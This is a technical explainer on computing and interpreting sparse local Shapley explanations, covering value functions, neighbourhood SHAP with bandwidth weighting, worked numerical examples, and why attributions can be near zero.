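# Sparse Local Shapley Explanations: Computing Them, Measuring Them and Testing Whether They Are True

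## What a sparse local explanation claims

A local Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the features the model used. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant from twenty features, and the score is low. The explanation gives each feature a signed number, called an attribution, for how much that feature raised or lowered the score. For example, a short employment history might have lowered it and a healthy savings account raised it. The twenty attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and an average score. The explanation is "local" because the attributions apply only to this applicant.

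Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1951 as a way to split what players earn by cooperating in a game. In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the amount to be split. Most people encounter the idea as SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, a method and software library that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

Attributions are often sparse, meaning that a handful of features hold nearly all of the total absolute attribution and the rest are near zero. The bank would then like to write that these few features explain the decision. That sentence can mean several different things, and the attributions alone do not establish all of them.

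People tend to want short explanations. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, cite a 2019 review by Miller which found that philosophers and social scientists almost all agree that, other things equal, an explanation with fewer causes is better. They also cite the finding that short-term memory holds about seven items. In a meeting-scheduling experiment in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants strongly preferred the explanation that cited fewer people's preferences, and the larger the difference in length, the more strongly they preferred it. But preference is weak evidence that short explanations work better. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites somewhat more direct evidence from a study of concept-based explanations by Ramaswamy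 and colleagues, in which the largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16 concepts per explanation and accuracy was highest with at most 8. The right number for tabular data seems to be an open question. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which deals with explaining tabular models by prototype cases, still lists the effect of explanation size on people's performance as a topic for future research.

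### The Shapley value of a feature

Take a model with m features and one case to explain. For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the expected model output when the features in S keep their actual values and something else replaces the rest. With every feature in the set, v is simply the prediction. With none, it is the average output over whatever supplies the replacements. The Shapley value of feature j averages the change in v when j joins a set that did not yet contain it:

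φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, including the empty set. The weight on S is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when all m features are put in random order. Of the m! possible orders, |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! have the features in S before j and all the others after it. The weights therefore sum to 1, and φ(j) is a weighted average.

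The −1 is worth checking when copying the formula from the literature. The preprint of *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021), a paper on comparing a prediction with similar cases, omits it and gives the weight as |S|! (m − |S|)! / m!. Those weights sum to (m + 1)/2 rather than 1, so they do not define an average. The published version has the correct weight.

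Everything that follows relies on two properties of the formula, efficiency and the null-player property. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to v(all features) − v(no features). This difference is the prediction gap, which is the prediction minus the mean prediction over the reference distribution. Efficiency holds because the changes in v along any one order of arrival sum to this difference, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. The null-player property, usually called the dummy axiom in the machine-learning literature, means that a feature gets exactly zero if its arrival never changes v. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues list both properties in their supplement, together with symmetry (features with identical contributions get identical attributions) and linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of attributions).

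For a given v, the Shapley formula is the only one that has all these properties, and people often cite that uniqueness as a reason to trust a SHAP plot. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that v is open to choice, and that different choices give very different attributions for the same model and case. For example, the null-player property guarantees zero attribution only for features that never change the value of v, and a feature can change that value even if the model never uses it.

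### What replaces an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so v needs replacement values from somewhere. A case that supplies them is a reference point.

Marginal replacement draws a reference point from the population without regard to the values of the features kept. To compute v for "age" alone, we keep the applicant's age, fill in the other nineteen values from a randomly chosen person, run the model, and average the output over many such people. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) calls this variant interventional and notes that popular algorithms such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute it. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's output for people who do not exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment.

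Conditional replacement draws only from cases that share the values of the features kept. This keeps the combinations realistic, but a feature the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give a small example with two features, x and y, and a model that outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly all cases are at (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and one very rare case is at (5, 5). The prediction for the rare case is 25, and the average prediction is about 2.5. Since x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, keeping x alone raises v to 25, and the conditional Shapley values split the gap of 22.5 evenly, giving 11.25 to each feature. Marginal replacement gives x zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and conditional Shapley values computed from the training data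 gave credit to the seven unused features as well. The choice of replacement alone can therefore give a sparse model an explanation with many features.

Single-reference replacement, or baseline replacement, takes all the missing values from one chosen case. v(S) is then the model's output on a hybrid of the explained case and the reference, so it requires no averaging. The explanation depends on which reference the analyst picks. This is an advantage when there is a natural choice, such as a typical approved applicant, but a drawback if nobody can defend the choice.

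When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions are the same, as Marzouk and colleagues note. The marginal Shapley value is always the average of the single-reference values over the population, so one can weight the reference points by their closeness to the explained case instead of counting them all equally. Other value functions draw replacements from a causal model of how the features influence each other.

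### A function to follow

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues open their paper with a simple function of two features, x₁ and x₂. The output is 2x₂² if x₁ is above 0 and −x₂² otherwise. The features are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The case to explain has x₂ = 2 and a positive x₁, so the prediction is 2 × 2² = 8.

The population-wide calculation needs four numbers.

- With no feature kept, half the population gives 2x₂² and half gives −x₂². The mean of x₂² is 1, so v(none) = ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5.
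- With x₁ kept, the switch is on and x₂ varies, so v(1) = 2 × 1 = 2.
- With x₂ kept at 2, the output is 8 half the time and −4 the other half, so v(2) = 2.
- With both kept, v(both) = 8.

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, each with weight ½. Feature 1 adds 1.5 if it comes first (from 0.5 to 2) and 6 if it comes second (from 2 to 8), an average of 3.75. Feature 2 has the same numbers, so it also gets 3.75. The total is 7.5, which matches the prediction gap of 8 − 0.5. The misprinted weight would have given each feature 4.5, for a total of 9, so comparing the total with the gap reveals the mistake.

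The calculation used only the sign of x₁, not its size. A case at x₁ = 3 and a case at x₁ = 0.01 therefore get the same explanation, 3.75 for each feature, although a small change in x₁ could move the second case across the boundary and change its prediction from 8 to −4. On the negative side, the attributions are −3.75 for feature 1 and −0.75 for feature 2 at any distance from the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue that feature 1 should get a larger absolute attribution near the boundary than far from it. They also show that the usual tabular version of LIME, another attribution method, which fits a simple linear model to perturbed inputs, is just as insensitive to the distance.

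Whether this is a defect depends on what one wanted to know. Both cases differ from a random member of the population in the same way, because they are on the positive side and half the population is not. The marginal Shapley value measures that difference correctly, but it does not measure how near the case lies to the switch. Someone who reads "local" as "about the neighbourhood of this case" will therefore misinterpret it.

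Calculating the attributions for one reference at a time shows what the average combines. A reference at (1, 1) is on the same side of the switch as the explained case. Swapping x₁ between the two changes nothing, so feature 1 gets exactly 0 and feature 2 gets the whole gap, 8 − 2 = 6. For a reference at (−1, 1), the output is −1. Feature 1 raises the output by 3 if it is added first and by 12 if it is added second, which averages to 7.5, and feature 2 gets the remaining 1.5 of the gap of 9. Over the whole population, feature 1 always gets 0 from references with positive x₁ and gets 7.5 on average from those with negative x₁. Its overall attribution of 3.75 is the midpoint of these two values. The even split between the features is an artefact of averaging lopsided comparisons, some favouring feature 2 and others favouring feature 1.

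### Three meanings of "these features explain it"

The bank's sentence can mean that the named features receive most of the credit. This is a claim about the attribution vector, and adding up the absolute values of the attributions shows whether it is true for a given value function.

A sparse local explanation can also mean that holding the named features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same or nearly the same while the other features vary over a stated range. A set of features with this property is called a sufficient set, and some methods search for such sets directly.

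A sparse local explanation can also mean that changing the named features changes the prediction. A rejected applicant is likely to understand it this way. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls such features "necessary".

These meanings differ even for a model with two yes-or-no features. Let the output be 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise (logical AND). For example, a lender might approve a loan only if the applicant has collateral (feature 1) and no fraud flag (feature 2). Suppose first that each feature is 1 for half the population, independently, and explain the approved case (1, 1). Then v(none) = 0.25, v(1) = v(2) = 0.5 and v(both) = 1, so each feature gets 0.375. Changing either feature to 0 would lead to rejection, but keeping just one fixed at 1 doesn't guarantee approval, because the other is 0 half the time.

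In a more realistic population, collateral is rare, with 10% of applicants having it, and a clean fraud record is common, at 90%. The four values become 0.09, 0.9, 0.1 and 1. Feature 1 gets ½ × (0.81 + 0.9) = 0.855 and feature 2 gets ½ × (0.01 + 0.1) = 0.055. The attribution is now very sparse, with 94% of the credit on collateral. Yet the model and the case are the same, and a fraud flag would still get this application rejected. Feature 2 gets little credit because almost everybody has a clean record, so having one hardly distinguishes this applicant from the population.

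The pattern is reversed for the case (0, 0), which the lender refuses. Holding either feature at 0 guarantees the refusal whatever the value of the other, and the application is still refused if only one feature changes.

| Explained case and population | Feature | Share of credit | How often the prediction survives if only this feature keeps its value | Does changing this feature alone flip the prediction? |
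|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), each feature is 1 for half the population | either | 50% | 50% | yes |
| (1, 1), feature 1 is 1 for 10%, feature 2 for 90% | 1 | 94% | 90% | yes |
| (1, 1), feature 1 is 1 for 10%, feature 2 for 90% | 2 | 6% | 10% | yes |
| (0, 0), each feature is 1 for half the population | either | 50% | 100% | no |

Claims about holding features fixed and claims about changing them have a fixed relation, though neither follows from the other. If holding a set of features fixed guarantees the prediction, any change that flips the prediction must alter at least one feature in that set. In the approved case, both features must be held fixed to guarantee the outcome, and changing either one can overturn it. In the refused case, holding either one fixed guarantees the outcome, and both must change to overturn it. The credit assigned to features has no such fixed relation to either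 kind of claim.

It does have a looser connection with holding, which Watson and colleagues explain. For a model with a yes-or-no output, v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. For the approved cases, the fourth column of the table gives v for a single feature. A Shapley value is therefore the average increase in that probability when the feature is added to a set, taken over many sets that nobody would name in an explanation. A reader who sees three features at the top of a chart wants to know about that set of three, but the chart shows averages over all the sets.

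### How often the meanings part in practice

The gap appears in real data as well as in contrived cases. Watson and colleagues took the k features with the highest SHAP values, for k from 1 to 9, and compared them with the best set of the same size that their own search could find, judged by how reliably the set produces the original prediction. They did this for 50 cases from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. The SHAP sets did worse at every size. Some of this was certain in advance, because the search chose its sets using the same measure. But the comparison does show that taking the features with the highest SHAP values does not, in general, find the set of that size that most reliably produces the original prediction.

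*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) tested both changing top-ranked features and holding them fixed. LIME and SHAP ranked the features for 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets, and search algorithms then looked for altered inputs that would flip the prediction. When only one of the top three features could change, the searches on the German credit data succeeded less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. When the top three were held fixed and all the other features could change, they almost always succeeded. Holding only one top-ranked feature fixed barely hindered the search on the German credit and Adult income data, so no top feature came close to determining the prediction by itself.

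The German credit data has twenty features, and seventeen free features offer far more room for a flip than one does, so the contrast in these numbers reflects the size of the sets as much as the quality of the ranking. The test of whether holding features fixed preserves the prediction is also severe, because a search algorithm looks for a combination that breaks the prediction, which a random draw from the population might miss. Mothilal and colleagues do find that a higher rank generally goes with a better chance of flipping the prediction, with one exception in the LIME rankings. A feature's credit is therefore informative about the effect of changing it, but far from a guarantee of a flip.

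In all of these tests, a claim that a feature holds or changes the prediction can be true over one range of inputs and false over another. In the running example, keeping x₂ = 2 does not hold the prediction at 8 over the whole population, because half the possible values of x₁ change it to −4. Credit is split evenly between the two features, and no sparse explanation is available. Among cases with positive x₁, feature 2 gets all the credit. Keeping it at 2 keeps the prediction at exactly 8, and changing it to anything other than −2 changes the prediction, while changing feature 1 has no effect. For a case at x₁ = 3, every reference point within a distance of 3 has positive x₁, but for a case at x₁ = 0.01, some of the nearest ones do not.

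## Computing Shapley values against similar cases

Neighbourhood SHAP, a method by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, replaces the equal weights of the marginal Shapley value with weights that favour references resembling the explained case. With the resulting neighbourhood Shapley values, the bank compares an applicant's score mainly with the scores of similar applicants.

### The procedure

1. Put the features on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature in euros would swamp a feature in years.
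2. Choose a distance D. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance for numerical features. For a categorical feature, they set the distance to 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.
3. Draw reference points from the population. For every set S of features and every reference, build a composite input with the case's own values for S and the reference's values for the rest. Run the model on all the composites and store the outputs.
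4. Give each reference the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. A reference identical to the case has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 3σ has weight 0.0001.
5. For each set S, take the weighted mean of the stored outputs: multiply each output by its reference's weight, add up, and divide by the sum of the weights. This is v(S).
6. Solve for the Shapley values. With few features, put all the v(S) into the Shapley formula. With many, KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values.
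7. Choose another bandwidth and repeat steps 4 to 6. The composites stay the same, so the model does not have to run again.

Reusing the same model runs for every bandwidth saves a lot of computation. In their timing tests, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used 11 features, 100 references and 50 bandwidths by default. Eleven features form 2,048 sets, so covering every set with every reference takes about 205,000 model runs. A method that generates new neighbours for each bandwidth, for example by adding random noise to the case, would need more than 10 million runs for all 50.

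The efficiency property still holds, but the prediction gap is now the prediction minus the weighted mean prediction. Local attributions therefore usually have a smaller total than population-wide ones, so a fair comparison uses each feature's share of the total absolute attribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that the method approximates. Neither set of attributions is therefore an inaccurate version of the other.

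### Near the switch and far from it

The running example is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, with a bandwidth of 0.5, each feature is normally distributed among the weighted references, with a mean of 8/9 of the case's value and a standard deviation of 1/3. This is because the features are standard normal and the weights are bell-shaped. The weighted mean of x₂² is therefore (16/9)² + 1/9 ≈ 3.27, and references with positive x₁ have 60.5% of the weight.

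- With no feature kept, v(none) = 3.27 × (2 × 0.605 − 0.395) = 2.67.
- With x₁ kept, the switch is on, so v(1) = 2 × 3.27 = 6.54.
- With x₂ kept at 2, v(2) = 4 × (2 × 0.605 − 0.395) = 3.26.
- With both kept, v(both) = 8.

Feature 1 adds 3.88 if it comes first and 4.74 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.31. Feature 2 gets 1.03. At x₁ = 2, almost no weight falls on references beyond the switch, so feature 1 gets less than a millionth and feature 2 gets 1.46. With an unlimited bandwidth, the values are the same as the population-wide ones.

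| Bandwidth | x₁ = 0.1: feature 1 | x₁ = 0.1: feature 2 | x₁ = 2: feature 1 | x₁ = 2: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4.16 | 2.49 | 0.10 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | 2.85 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Near the switch, feature 1's share of the credit rises from 50% to 63%, 81% and 93% as the bandwidth shrinks. Its raw attribution rises and then falls because the gap divided among the features also shrinks. At x₁ = 2, the credit also becomes sparse, but it shifts away from feature 1.

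Feature 2's values at x₁ = 2 are small because close neighbours have nearly the same x₂ as the case, which leaves little difference to explain. The model is equally sensitive to x₂ at every bandwidth. The sign of the 1.46 depends on how the data are distributed. Values of x₂ near 0 are more common than extreme ones, so the neighbours' weighted mean x₂ is 1.78 and they mostly lie below the case. If the population were spread evenly around x₂ = 2, the weighted mean of x₂² would be 4.125 and feature 2 would get 8 − 8.25 = −0.25.

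### The link to kernel regression

The weighted mean in step 5 is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which estimates an unknown curve at a point by averaging the observed values, with more weight on nearby observations. With no feature kept, it gives a smoothed version of the model's output at the explained case. The neighbourhood attributions therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and this smoothed value.

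Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that the same formula is a form of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from points drawn from another. Here the points are drawn from the whole population and weighted to represent the neighbourhood. Dividing by the sum of the weights, called self-normalising, avoids having to know the neighbourhood's total probability.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call this estimator unbiased in their preprint and consistent in the published version. The second term is correct, because the estimate approaches the right answer as the number of references grows. Whiteley notes in the lecture slides *Importance Sampling* that self-normalised estimates are biased in finite samples. The estimate is a ratio of two random averages, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values.

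Suppose half the population has output 0 and weight 1, and the other half has output 1 and weight 0.1. The true weighted mean is 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. With a single reference, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that reference's output, which averages 0.5. With two references, the average estimate is 0.30. In this example, using too few references biases the local estimate towards the population-wide mean of 0.5.

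With a fixed list of references, nearly all the weight ends up on the closest one as the bandwidth shrinks, and the attributions approach the single-reference values against that neighbour. They reach zero only if the neighbour is identical to the case or if swapping in its feature values never changes the model's output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that the neighbourhood values converge to 0 as the bandwidth goes to 0, which is right for a continuous model and an unlimited supply of references.

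### Choosing the bandwidth

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest, as one option, choosing the bandwidth so that the closest 25% of references hold no more than 75% of the weight. In the running example, at x₁ = 0.1 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the closest quarter holds practically all the weight. The bandwidth would have to be about 1.35 to satisfy the rule, and the attributions would then be 3.9 and 3.1, close to the even split that the local method was meant to improve on.

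Another check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). It gives the number of equally weighted references that would be as informative. Owen describes a simulation of 10,000 runs with an effective sample size of 4.9, in which one run held 43% of the weight. In the running example with 1,000 references and a bandwidth of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 39 at x₁ = 0.1 but about 7 at x₁ = 2, where the data are thinner. A bandwidth that works for typical applicants may therefore leave very few references to compare with an unusual applicant.

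The right bandwidth also depends on the number of features. The squared distance between two randomly chosen people averages 2 per standardised feature, so it averages 4 for two features and 40 for twenty. Copying a bandwidth from a model with few features to one with many will usually concentrate the weight on very few references. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance can mislead in high dimensions, and suggest using a distance learned by a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) instead.

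They recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths from 0 to three times the number of features, and comparing the weighted and unweighted histograms of the references. This seems better than relying on any single rule for choosing the bandwidth. An attribution that stays large over a wide range is a more robust finding than one that appears at a single setting. If an analyst tries several bandwidths and reports the one with the shortest explanation, the sparsity is partly a result of that choice.

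### One weight per reference or one per set

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues define the weights in two ways and do not choose between them. The main text uses set-by-set weights, which measure distance over the absent features only, so a reference's weight changes with the set S. The supplement's formula for KernelSHAP uses fixed weights, where each reference has one weight, computed from all the features and used for every set. The two give identical results in the running example because its features are independent and the weight is a product of one factor per feature. With correlated features, one can give credit to an unused feature when the other gives it none.

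Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8, the model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the case is at (0, 2), and σ² is 2. Cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, so the weighted mean of x₁ among the references is 0.476. Under both kinds of weight, v(none) equals this mean, and v is 0 once x₁ is kept at 0.

The two weightings differ when only x₂ is kept. With fixed weights, the references and their weights don't change and the model ignores x₂, so v(2) is still 0.476. Feature 1 gets −0.48 and feature 2 gets 0. With set-by-set weights, only closeness to x₁ = 0 counts, because x₁ is the only absent feature, and the weighted mean of x₁ drops to 0. Adding either feature first then lowers v from 0.476 to 0, and adding the second changes nothing, so each gets −0.24.

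| How absent values are replaced | Feature 1 (used) | Feature 2 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| marginal, whole population | 0 | 0 |
| neighbourhood, fixed weights | −0.48 | 0 |
| neighbourhood, set-by-set weights | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| conditional, whole population | −0.80 | +0.80 |

With fixed weights, a feature the model ignores always gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, because keeping it changes neither the composites' outputs nor their weights. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state that their method satisfies all the Shapley axioms. This is true with either kind of weight, but the axioms apply to v, and set-by-set weights let a feature the model ignores change v, so it can get a nonzero value.

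An advantage of set-by-set weights is that the distance over the absent features is exactly the composite's distance from the explained case, since the two differ only in those features. A reference that differs greatly in a kept feature does no harm, because the case's own value replaces the reference's. Set-by-set weights also leave more usable references. At (2, 2) in the running example, with 1,000 references and one feature absent, the effective sample size is about 86 instead of 7.

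For a sparse explanation, fixed weights still seem the better default, because a reader will take a non-zero attribution as a sign that the model used the feature. They are also simpler to compute, because the neighbourhood value is a weighted average of the single-reference values. An analyst can store one attribution per feature and reference, then change the bandwidth with a few multiplications. Set-by-set weights require storing the output for every set and reference.

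The conditional row of the table comes from a different kind of weighting, though the formulas look alike. *The Kernel SHAP Method*, a guide to the shapr software, describes weights that also depend on the set but measure how close each reference is to the explained case in the features that are kept. The weighted references are meant to approximate the population's distribution given those values. The guide suggests using only the most heavily weighted references, for example those that together hold 90% of the weight.

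### Inputs that could not occur

Impossible combinations, such as the nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment, become rarer when the replacement values come from similar people. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a ring. Mixing the coordinates of two distant points often produces a point off the ring, while mixing those of close neighbours produces a point near it.

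They tested the idea on four datasets by training classifiers to tell real cases from composites. Across ten runs, the classifiers were much worse at this when the bandwidth was small. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state the assumption that the classifiers could recognise unrealistic composites. If that holds, the result is evidence that the composites look realistic. The result is also partly to be expected, because a composite made from a very close neighbour is almost a copy of the original case.

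Unrealistic composites also let a dishonest developer hide discrimination. The developer can build a model that discriminates when the input is a real person but not when the input looks artificial. An explanation method that mostly queries artificial inputs will then make the model look fair. Slack and colleagues published this kind of attack in 2020, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues repeated it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Their deceptive model used only race for inputs that looked real, and only an unrelated column for the rest.

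With a bandwidth of 0.5, the unrelated column had no effect on the neighbourhood values, and race had a larger share of the credit than under KernelSHAP. This was a small test of one attack on one dataset, averaged over ten randomly chosen people. The attack was designed to defeat methods that draw references from the whole population, and the experiment does not test whether the neighbourhood method would resist a developer who expected nearby references.

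Closeness does not guarantee that a combination is possible either. Someone aged 30 and someone aged 31 are neighbours, but swapping their ages without swapping their birth years produces a contradiction. *RelShap* (2026) deals with this problem more directly, by discovering dependencies between features and filling in absent values from a lookup table. If the table lacks the values a case needs, the method cannot construct the background point. *RelShap* also reports that using the training data or the full dataset as references makes a negligible difference as long as their distributions match. Switching between those two sets is a much smaller change than restricting the references to a neighbourhood.

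### When an attribution changes sign

A feature can raise a prediction relative to the population and lower it relative to similar cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a case at the bottom of a dip in the model's output. The output there is still above the population average, so the marginal Shapley value is positive, but it is below the output for every close neighbour, so the neighbourhood value is negative.

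Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found a change of this kind in data on bicycle rentals. The explained case had a normalised temperature of 0.82, compared with a median of 0.50. Temperature got a positive attribution when the case was compared with the whole population, but a negative one at small bandwidths. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 in the whole dataset and −0.08 among cases within 0.05 of this temperature. They conclude that warmth generally increases rentals but that the effect reverses on very hot days.

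The conclusion is plausible but poorly supported. A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and it describes the recorded rentals, not the model. The model is also an XGBoost model of daily rentals in the main text but a LightGBM model of hourly rentals in the supplement (both methods combine many decision trees). According to the supplement, the model predicted 110.7 rentals for an hour that had 218, though an explanation can accurately describe a model even when the model's prediction is wrong.

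The other sign change concerns a house-price model for Boston. The dwelling being explained was in an area where the dataset classed 18.76% of residents as "lower status". This feature had a negative attribution when the dwelling was compared with the whole population, but a positive one when it was compared with similar areas. The feature's correlation with house value was −0.76 overall and +0.15 in a band of ±1% around the case. The dataset has only 506 entries, so few fall within that band. The model also predicted a value of 16.4 (in thousands of dollars) for this dwelling, when the actual value was 23.2.

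Both examples show that the reference population can change the sign of an attribution, so a short list of "factors that lowered your score" might depend on which population is used. The sign does not show whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output. At the bottom of a dip, the neighbourhood value is negative and a change in either direction would raise the output. An applicant who wants to know whether more or less of something would help needs the model's output at the altered value.

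### LIME, local linear fits and smoothing

LIME also has a bandwidth, but in its usual version for tabular data, the bandwidth controls how quickly an input's weight falls as fewer of its features match the case. This version divides each feature into bins, draws random values from across the whole range, and counts a feature as a match if the drawn value falls in the same bin as the case's value. For a case at (1, 1, 1), the input (1, 1, 10,000) can therefore get more weight than (1, 2, 2), although it is much further away. Two cases that share a bin on every feature get the same explanation.

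Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare the methods on a model that outputs x₃ if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. All three features of the explained case are 1.001, and the population is uniform between −2 and 2. LIME gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ values of 0.028, 0.018 and 0.624, and population-wide SHAP gives 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819. At a bandwidth of 0.5, they report neighbourhood values of 0.063, 0.074 and 0.079. An exact calculation for that bandwidth gives about 0.125, 0.125 and 0.002, so the reported numbers probably contain substantial sampling error. The exact values support their argument more strongly, because x₃ averages nearly the same among close neighbours as in the explained case, which differs from them in being just past the thresholds for x₁ and x₂.

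Another local method fits a straight-line model to the outputs around the case, but this can go wrong where the neighbourhood includes a jump. In the running example at x₁ = −0.1, x₂ = 2, the output falls by 4 for each unit increase in x₂. With a bandwidth of 0.5, about 39% of the weight lies on the positive side of the switch, where raising x₂ increases the output at a faster rate. An ordinary weighted linear fit averages the two effects and gives x₂ a slope of about +0.66, which has the wrong sign for this case. The neighbourhood Shapley value for feature 2 is −0.30, because keeping x₁ at its actual value excludes the other side of the switch.

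Ghalebikesabi and colleagues object more generally that a simple model that fits well everywhere might as well replace the complicated one, while the coefficients of one that fits badly near the case are hard to trust. Their method doesn't require choosing a simple model, but it still requires a distance and a bandwidth. Too narrow a bandwidth can cause problems for both approaches. *s-LIME* (2022) finds that with LIME's current design, the fitted model may degenerate as the bandwidth tends to zero.

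Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which is easy to confuse with the neighbourhood method. It averages the population-wide attributions of cases near the one being explained. At x₁ = 0.1 and a bandwidth of 0.5, it attributes 0.67 to feature 1 and 1.49 to feature 2, because feature 1's positive attributions on one side of the switch largely cancel its negative ones on the other. At x₁ = 2, it attributes 3.20 to feature 1 and 2.84 to feature 2. Feature 1 therefore gets less credit near the switch than far from it, whereas the neighbourhood method gives it more.

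Smoothing is useful when the case's own values are uncertain, for example when a fitness model uses a body weight from an unreliable scale. It can also expose unstable attributions. One person in the Adult income data had a high income, but the model gave this a 9% probability. For this person, population-wide SHAP gave age a positive attribution and education a negative one, but both signs reversed once the smoothing bandwidth exceeded 1.

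### Later choices of reference

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses a later variant that selects background cases similar to the anomaly, measured by weighted cosine similarity, instead of weighting every case. The selection is easy to add to existing SHAP software, which accepts any list of background cases. However, cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths, so a household that uses exactly twice as much energy in every hour counts as a perfect match. The method therefore suits questions about the shape of consumption better than questions about its level.

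A variant with a similar motive keeps the whole population but uses the median prediction instead of the mean. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, object that a mean prediction may not belong to any actual patient, and that a few very long predicted survival times can distort it. They take the median of the outputs for each set of features, so the comparison is with the patient whose prediction is in the middle. In their heart-attack data, this was a 59-year-old with a history of congestive heart failure. The comparison becomes easier to describe to a patient, but the median patient may still be very different from the one being treated.

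## Finding out where the zeros come from

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that neighbourhood Shapley values are sparser than population-wide ones. Before the bank draws any conclusion from this sparsity, it needs to know why a particular attribution is near zero. It can be near zero because the model doesn't respond to the feature near this applicant, which is what most readers will assume. It can also be near zero because of the choice of references, contributions that cancel, or a software setting that drops all but ten features.

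### The model is flat near the case

Suppose a lender's decision tree gives 40 points to anyone who earns less than 30,000. Everyone else gets 60 points if their debts exceed 10,000 and 80 otherwise. An applicant earns 50,000 and owes 4,000, and every reference with noticeable weight also earns over 30,000 and owes under 10,000. Each cell of the tree sets separate limits for each feature, so mixing the values of two people in the same cell produces a composite that is also in that cell. Every composite therefore scores 80, and all the attributions are exactly zero.

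Suppose the applicant now owes 9,000, and a quarter of the weight is on people who owe more than 10,000. Debt gets 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. Income still gets zero, although the tree tests income first. This zero describes the model correctly, because no income among these neighbours would change the score. It does not apply outside the neighbourhood, where an income of 25,000 would cost the applicant 40 points.

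The analyst can use the stored model outputs to check whether the model is flat in feature j. For each reference and each set of kept features, two composites differ only in feature j. The analyst takes the absolute difference between their outputs and averages it over the sets with the Shapley weights, then over the references with the neighbourhood weights. If this mean absolute change is near zero although the references differ in feature j, the model really is flat there. KernelSHAP samples only some of the sets, so the analyst may have to run some of the missing composites.

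A quicker test is to vary the feature while holding the applicant's other features fixed, but this can miss an interaction. If the model outputs x₁ × x₂ and the applicant has x₂ = 0, varying x₁ alone doesn't change the output, though it would for a neighbour with x₂ = 1.

### The references share the feature's value

If a reference and the case have the same value for a feature, swapping that value changes nothing, so its single-reference attribution is exactly zero, however strongly the model depends on the feature. Weighting references by closeness gives more weight to those that share values with the case, so it produces some sparsity automatically.

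The effect is strongest for categorical features. Suppose a model adds 10 points for owning a home and 5 points for each standard deviation of income. Half the population owns a home, and income is normally distributed and independent of home ownership. The applicant owns a home and has an income one standard deviation above the mean. A reference who rents is at distance 1 from the applicant on the housing feature, so at a bandwidth of 0.5, renting multiplies the reference's weight by exp(−4), or 0.018.

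| Bandwidth | Home ownership | Income | Ownership's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.69 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

Ownership is worth 10 points at every bandwidth, but at a bandwidth of 0.2 almost no renters remain to compare the applicant with. Income's credit fades more slowly because the neighbours still differ a little in income. If the analyst turns ownership into a 0/1 column and standardises it, owners and renters are 2 units apart instead of 1, and ownership's credit already disappears at larger bandwidths.

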